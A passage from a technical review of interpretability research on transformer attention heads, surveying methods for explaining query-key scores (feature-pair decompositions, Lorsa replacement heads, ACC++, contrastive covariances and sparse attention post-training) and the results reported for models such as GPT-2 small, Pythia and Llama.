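Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the results were poor because no reasonable number of these features can reproduce attention patterns. They also considered that the training setup might be at fault instead.

One plausible training problem is using squared error as the loss. Suppose a head can attend to two positions and the true weight on "Sally" is 0.95, but the features give it a weight of 0.01. With the KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the score for "Sally" is the difference between the two weights, or 0.94 in size. With squared error, the gradient also passes through a nearly flat part of the softmax, which shrinks it to about 0.04. Training with squared error would therefore correct the worst mistakes very slowly.

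Some evidence goes against this explanation. The team also tried predicting the attention weights directly, without a softmax, which would avoid the flat gradient, and they report the same small group of induction features in almost all their variations. The 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small don't settle the question either, because they used the KL divergence and got accurate patterns but also let every query feature interact with every key feature. Training a diagonal model with the KL divergence on the same layers would separate the effects of the loss and the restriction.

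In both projects, a few hundred to about a thousand features seem to account for most of the explanation, whatever the size of the dictionary. The evidence is stronger in GPT-2 small, where the features reproduced the attention patterns well. In Anthropic's experiments, the 1,000 induction features accounted for most of an inaccurate explanation, so they are weaker evidence of how many features a complete explanation would need.

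Because they suspected that the architecture was to blame, Jermyn and colleagues turned to higher-rank features. The features described so far have rank 1, since each has a single activation on the query side and a single activation on the key side. A higher-rank feature has a short vector on each side, and its contribution to the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \mathbf{p}_f(i) \cdot \mathbf{r}_f(j).$$

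One such feature could handle many related matches. For instance, a feature for repeated surnames could use its vectors to encode which surname is present and contribute strongly only when the surnames match. With rank-1 features, the same behaviour might need a separate feature for every surname or group of surnames.

The drawback is that each feature can hide part of the interaction. A researcher may know that the surname feature contributed 4 to a score without knowing which parts of the two vectors matched. The problem grows with the feature's rank. In a head with 64 dimensions, a single feature of rank 64 could reproduce every score exactly, but it would just repeat the head's original query-key computation.

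The team's next two papers on attention used other methods. Kamath and colleagues used existing dictionaries three months later, and Luger and colleagues studied heads across many texts in 2026. Luger and colleagues wrote that attention layers still had no counterpart to transcoders. They suspect that sums of rank-1 heads cannot approximate every real head well. They think most units of attention might have a rank between 2 and 6, which would be manageable, but that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

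Their suspicion is not quite a negative result for QK diagonalization, because a rank-1 head has its own softmax and copies only one direction, whereas QK diagonalization adds up all the scores before a single softmax. Enough rank-1 terms can always reproduce the scores exactly, as the singular value decomposition does. It is still unknown whether a few active, interpretable terms can do so, but Jermyn and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult.

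### Dividing the weights into query and key parts

A later project, with one of the two researchers behind the GPT-2 small experiments among its authors, divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split every weight matrix into a sum of simple parts called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-1 matrix that reads one direction and writes another. If subcomponent $a$ of $W_Q$ reads direction $e_a$ and writes $g_a$, and subcomponent $c$ of $W_K$ reads $e_c$ and writes $g_c$, the score of a head is

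$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} (e_a \cdot x_i)\,(g_a \cdot g_c)\,(e_c \cdot x_j),$$

where the middle product uses only the entries that belong to that head. This has the same form as the sum over feature pairs.

The training objective is different, however. The parts must add up to the original matrices, with any remainder tracked separately, and only a few should be necessary on any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, the method removes them, wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to damage the model's output as much as possible. Dictionaries trained on attention patterns are not tested this way, so they could reproduce a pattern through a different mechanism from the model's.

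Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The attention subcomponents typically span several heads, and they describe the QK circuit as a set of interactions between pairs of subcomponents. They measure these interactions both from the weights alone and on data, which addresses the earlier concern that a large coefficient may connect things that never occur together.

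In one example, a query subcomponent is active on certain copula verbs (forms of "to be" and similar verbs) and interacts with two key subcomponents. Its interaction with one detects "it" followed by a copula verb, and its interaction with the other plays a largely overlapping role. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, also reports subcomponent pairs for attending to the previous token and for moving information across syntax boundaries.

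Previous-token attention needs only one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which the model uses on nearly every token. This description is far shorter than a table of thousands of feature pairs. But the method would have trouble separating the circuits in a layer if many of them were active on every token, because it relies on different inputs needing different parts. The description also leaves the query-key product and the softmax that follows it unchanged.

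## Low-rank subspaces, replacement heads and sparser attention

An attention score in GPT-2 small splits into 10,000 feature pairs when the query and key each have 100 active features. The same score splits into at most 64 terms along the singular directions of $W_{QK}$, because the head has only 64 dimensions. Some researchers therefore look for better units inside the existing heads. Others replace the heads, or retrain the model so that fewer interactions need explaining.

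### A few singular directions per score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of the singular terms usually account for an attention score. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a score of 4.5 is the sum of 3.0, 1.8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. The last four add up to −0.3, and adding the 1.8 would make the total positive, so the signal is 3.0 and 1.8. In GPT-2 small, this typically leaves 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three.

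The directions are fixed, but which ones matter depends on the prompt. Once Franco and Crovella know the relevant directions for a score, they measure how much each earlier head wrote along them at the query and key positions. From this they build a graph of heads that influence where other heads attend, using one forward pass. They applied the method to 256 indirect object identification prompts, and interventions showed that the connections in the graph generally affect the model's ability to do the task.

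This simplifies the multiplication, since each remaining term is a product of two numbers. It doesn't account for competition between positions, because the rule is applied to one score at a time and would count a direction that raised every position's score equally. The analysis also leaves out MLP layers and heads that attend to the first token, so it can't explain what makes a head switch off.

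### Removing signals until the attention drops

The successor to this method, ACC++, includes the softmax. (An intermediate version, ACC, used a linear approximation to it.) Franco and colleagues explain a single attention weight as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
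3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them from the top, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The key side works the same way, except that removing a signal can also change the keys of competing positions. The explanation consists of the signals that had to be removed. The procedure starts from components that directly affect the model's answer and is repeated for each head it reaches.

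The test is whether the attention weight drops, so it doesn't count a signal that raises all scores equally. It does count a signal that increases attention to "Sally" only by lowering the first token's score, even though that signal wouldn't appear in a list of the feature pairs behind the score for "Sally".

The graphs are much smaller than those from ACC. These are the averages for indirect object identification, along with the share of signals that passed a test of interpretability:

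| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the interpretability test, a language model read texts where a signal was strong and wrote a short description of the signal. A judge model then checked the description against those texts and random ones. A signal passed if its description fitted the strong texts more often than the random ones, by a margin unlikely to be chance. Franco and colleagues point out that this test separates signal from noise but does not measure how good a description is. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small and 0.60 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for a published set of SAE features.

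The largest model did worst, but three models are too few to establish a trend. One possible problem is that singular directions must be perpendicular to one another, but features need not be. A head that handles several hundred matches has to fit them into its few dimensions, so some directions will mix several meanings.

Results from ACC++ also support the earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that the same task can involve different mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the graphs depended heavily on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

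The graph is almost the reverse of a standard attribution graph. Each edge between components represents something that made a head attend where it did, and the graph omits what the heads copied, except in the last step to the output. It covers one prompt at a time and explains why an attention weight exceeds a threshold, but not the weight's exact value.

### Subspaces for a feature chosen in advance

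Singular directions come from the weights alone. Researchers who already suspect what a head is matching can search for that match directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that do not. They compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\, k_+^\top\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\, k_-^\top\bigr],$$

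where $k_+$ is a matching key, $k_-$ is a non-matching one, and the averages run over many examples. If the two kinds of key are otherwise alike, everything else cancels and $\Delta C$ contains only the interaction due to the match. Its singular vectors give the directions that encode the feature in queries and in keys. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of its squared size gives the feature's rank.

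The first test of the method used a single head trained on a problem with a known answer. Each of 16 positions carries a class label and two hidden variables. A separate vector contains the hidden variables of one position, encoded differently, and the head has to find that position and report its label. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered their ranks correctly. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from the original position to the new one, while making the same swap in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

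The toy problem also showed two ways the method can mislead. When the head had enough dimensions, it split each variable into independent parts, so the units the researchers had defined were coarser than the ones the head used. When it had too few, it packed both variables into the same space, and the method no longer recovered them cleanly.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick items of a requested category out of a list. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, the query-key match had rank 1, and keys and queries for the same category lined up. Swapping coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another, for example from a fruit to an animal. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads must use other information as well.

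In a second task, the model reads a list of objects in labelled boxes and must say which box contains the jam. A head can find the answer by order (the jam came second, so it attends to the second box) or by the word "jam" itself. The order match usually had rank 2 or 3, and the word match rank 9 or 10. Changing either match moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it.

Luger and colleagues guess that most units of attention have a rank between 2 and 6. The order match has a rank within this range, while the word match has a higher one. But the researchers defined both features themselves, and the toy problem shows that a head may divide things up differently.

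The subspaces also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word and an unexplained remainder. Lee and colleagues remove the order part first, so any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards the order part. In one example, the split revealed that the order part favoured the wrong box, a mistake that the final attention pattern could have hidden.

The method reduces the multiplication to a few dimensions that people can name. It deals with competition only in part, because it compares only boxes. Anything that raises the scores of all the boxes equally cancels out, but the comparison cannot show why the head attends to a box instead of the first token. The bigger restriction is that a researcher has to know what to look for.

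### Heads on narrow prompts and on ordinary text

A clean result on one task may say little about what a head usually does. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis partly for this reason.

The head that joins the two parts of a year, for example, was already known to help Claude 3.5 Haiku track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of these behaviours. A comparison of matching and non-matching line breaks would have found only the line-break behaviour.

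The researchers tested the head that seemed to link Ivory Coast with Zambia on 185 sentences. Each sentence listed five cities as belonging to a country, but one of them was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The query and key vectors were consistent with this result. After multiplication by the head's weights, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine −0.47) and was nearly perpendicular to those of other cities.

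Many of the texts on which the head is active do not fit this explanation. Some contain no places, and others have attention between places in the same region. The controlled sentences isolated a real mechanism, but it is only part of what the head does.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions shows the opposite problem. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, which fits the guess that it has a single general function, but researchers who classified its behaviour by task might count several functions.

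HeadVis helps researchers check whether an explanation of a score generalises, but it does not simplify the multiplication or explain the competition. Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads use competition to set priorities, by attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. A head could do this by giving the first kind higher scores, so researchers could not identify the rule from either kind's score alone.

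### Attention superposition

In attention superposition, one head contributes to several unrelated behaviours, and one behaviour is spread across several heads. A 2024 toy model, which He and colleagues cite, fits five attentional behaviours into two heads. If real models do the same, explaining one head's scores explains only part of a behaviour, mixed with parts of others.

Finding that a head has several functions does not establish superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons. A head can write along a different direction for each behaviour, and Luger and colleagues point out that later layers could then separate the behaviours using that head alone.

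Jermyn and colleagues looked for evidence with the multitoken transcoders mentioned earlier. They trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature has an activation at every source position, and a fixed list of weights that combines the original heads' attention patterns into a pattern of its own. If $\ell_{fh}$ is the weight of feature $f$ on head $h$, the amount that reaches position $i$ is

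$$\sum_j \Bigl( \sum_h \ell_{fh}\, A^h_{ij} \Bigr) z_f(j) .$$

A decoder vector then turns this number into the feature's output. For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

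Jermyn and colleagues treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but there are other explanations. A feature that can mix patterns is more flexible, and can even subtract one pattern from another. Many of their features did this, attending positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Several heads may also do similar jobs, as the backup heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment seemed to. A feature would then use all of them, even though a researcher could understand each head separately.

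Behaviours may extend across layers too. The team trained SAEs on the value vectors of two layers, first separately and then together. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features to reach the same error. This is good evidence that heads in different layers carry related information, but again it doesn't show that the individual heads are uninterpretable.

A year later, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but becomes clear from several heads together. Until then, attention superposition remains a plausible hypothesis, and it is too early to assume it is the main reason heads are hard to explain.

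### Replacing a layer with simpler heads

Jermyn and colleagues tried the most ambitious response, an attention replacement layer with many simple heads. It is hard to decide what counts as a simple head. A penalty that favours small heads too strongly will break up an induction head that copies many kinds of content, while one that is too weak will leave unrelated behaviours in the same head.

They found a penalty that handles both cases in theory. For each head, it is

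$$\bigl[\, \lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_* \,\bigr]^\beta, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

When $\beta = 0.75$ and all singular values are 1, two unrelated behaviours, each with a rank-1 QK circuit and a rank-1 OV circuit, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads. In one head, the singular values of each circuit sum to 2, so the penalty is $4^{0.75}$, or about 2.8, and splitting the behaviours lowers it. An induction head whose QK and OV circuits both have rank 10 has a penalty of $100^{0.75}$, about 32. If its output is split among ten heads, each needs the full QK circuit, so the total penalty is $10 \times 10^{0.75}$, about 56, which is higher than for the single head.

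The team thinks the approach could probably work despite the training problems, but they turned to narrower experiments. If it had worked, it would have addressed attention superposition, but each new head would still have contained a product and a softmax.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they explain neither the query-key multiplication nor the competition. Many of their features were still interpretable. For example, one feature attends to the 2s in a list of 1s with a few 2s, and to the first break in the pattern in repetitive code. Induction features had similar head weights and relied mostly on known induction heads.

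Jermyn and colleagues also used the features to test whether attention behaviours fall into distinct types. Some behaviours should copy a single direction, and others, such as induction, should copy many. They grouped features by their head weights, expecting many small groups and a few large ones. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly, with no clear boundary between narrow and broad behaviours.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

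The QK and OV circuits have separate weights, but a model may still use them together in regular ways. If it often moves a certain kind of content from a certain kind of position, one feature could describe both the content and the position. A multitoken transcoder can learn such a feature, but an ordinary SAE cannot, because it learns from one position at a time and has no information about where the content goes.

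Jermyn and colleagues first compared the two by following SAE features through the heads that moved them most on a given text. The multitoken features looked somewhat cleaner, which they considered weak evidence.

They then let an SAE determine the feature activations and trained a separate decoder to predict the attention output from them, with each feature moving through one head. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder trained only on attention, and they often attended broadly or mixed several meanings. The joint model had somewhat lower error when very few features were active, but otherwise its error was comparable or substantially higher.

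The second comparison is more convincing because both sides were restricted to one head. It suggests that where a head attends and what it copies are coupled, and that a dictionary trained on the residual stream may not provide the best units for attention.

### Lorsa

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is a replacement layer that does learn its own attention patterns. He and colleagues train it to predict the output of an attention layer from the layer's input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction at the positions it attends to and writes one direction at the position it attends from, so its activation is a single number:

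$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (w_v \cdot x_j).$$

At each token, the layer keeps only the heads with the largest activations.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

The researchers also wanted each head to match one query direction with one key direction, but performance dropped as they reduced the number of QK dimensions. They kept the original size, 64 or 128 dimensions, and saved parameters by letting groups of heads share a QK circuit. The drop in performance is further evidence that rank-1 matches are not enough. There are also more attention patterns to explain than before, 96 per layer instead of 12 in Pythia, although each output feature now depends on only one of them.

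Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. In 24 automated comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in six, the SAEs scored higher in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads, such as induction heads for the token "you" or for last names. He and colleagues also report a new type that performs induction on characters within tokens.

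Several heads can work together to identify a number. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify the second number in the same way.

According to He and colleagues, about a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviours that several original heads share. For instance, the "you" head draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia. But both are recognisable induction heads, so this is not the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

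When several heads share a behaviour, Lorsa replaces their separate attention scores with one, but the query-key multiplication and the softmax remain. Lorsa also keeps only the most active heads, which adds another kind of competition, since a head can drop out just because others became more active.

Lorsa may also restrict each head's output too much. Luger and colleagues argue that attention SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa all split a behaviour such as induction into many features because each feature can write only one direction. The separate Lorsa heads for "you" and for last names could be parts of the same mechanism.

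Lorsa learns to match the original layer's output, and its QK circuits do not simply copy the original ones. It could therefore separate behaviours that the original heads mix together, but it could also reach the right output by basing attention on different features. Taking the features that Lorsa identifies and changing them in the original heads' queries and keys would help distinguish these possibilities.

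### Transcoders and replacement heads in one graph

A Lorsa head has a single activation and writes to a single direction, so it can be a node in an attribution graph alongside transcoder features. He et al. tried this early on with a toy transformer and report finding clean circuits for the whole model. In February 2026 their team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, introduced Complete Replacement Models, which combine transcoders with Lorsa for full language models, according to the news section of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*.

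Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using dictionaries dated April 2026 in Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B*. Circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa heads. Selecting a triangle shows the individual features and the query-key feature pairs that contributed most to that head's attention. A user can therefore look up why a head attended to "Sally" alongside the value path, whereas a standard graph would show only an edge.

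The graph makes the missing step visible without making it linear, because softmax still separates the scores from the head's output.

The other concern is accumulated error. Kamath and colleagues decided against replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders for this reason, and a Complete Replacement Model, which uses Lorsa instead, faces the same risk. The share of each graph made up of error terms therefore matters as much as the readability of its nodes.

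### Retraining a model to attend less

Instead of approximating a complicated model, researchers can train the model to become simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate $G_{ij}$ to every connection between two positions in every head. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the head's output before $W_O$ becomes

$$r_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \Pr(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}} .$$

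Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above. An additional penalty for departing from the original model's predictions makes training more stable.

The gates partly change how positions compete. Each gate depends only on the query and key at its two positions, so a strong match elsewhere cannot close it. But the softmax still runs over all positions, including those with closed gates, and determines how much passes through an open gate. A head can also switch itself off by closing its gates, without having to send its attention to the first token.

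The researchers retrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B. Loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. Only 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo remained open. For GPT-2, that is at most about nine connections per head in a text of 64 tokens.

Retraining also made circuits smaller. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer before retraining, and 9 afterwards. Across several tasks and both models, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

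The researchers also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs. Over ten graphs, 90% of an edge's attribution came from 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero. There are far fewer scores to explain, but each one still multiplies features from two positions.

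In a graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". The features behind their attention resemble those that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers describe the two results as agreeing. However, "opposite" features acted on the query side in Claude, while in the sparse GPT-2 they acted mainly on the key side, as did "large" features, and the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed tokens. The prompts and models were different, so both accounts could be right, but similar features do not guarantee the same mechanism.

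The same caution applies to a model before and after retraining. Similar losses and benchmark scores show that the two versions behave alike, but the retraining is meant to reorganise how the model produces that behaviour. The circuit sizes don't show whether the nine copying heads are the core of the original 61, with the redundant ones gone, or have taken over work that the original model distributed differently.

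Researchers could test this fairly directly, because training starts from the original weights and keeps the same heads. They could find a match in the sparse model, suppress its features in the same heads of the original, and check whether attention and the answer change as in the sparse model. If both do, the sparse model is a useful guide to the original. Without such a test, its circuits explain only the sparse model. That would be enough for a developer willing to deploy the sparse model despite its slightly higher loss.
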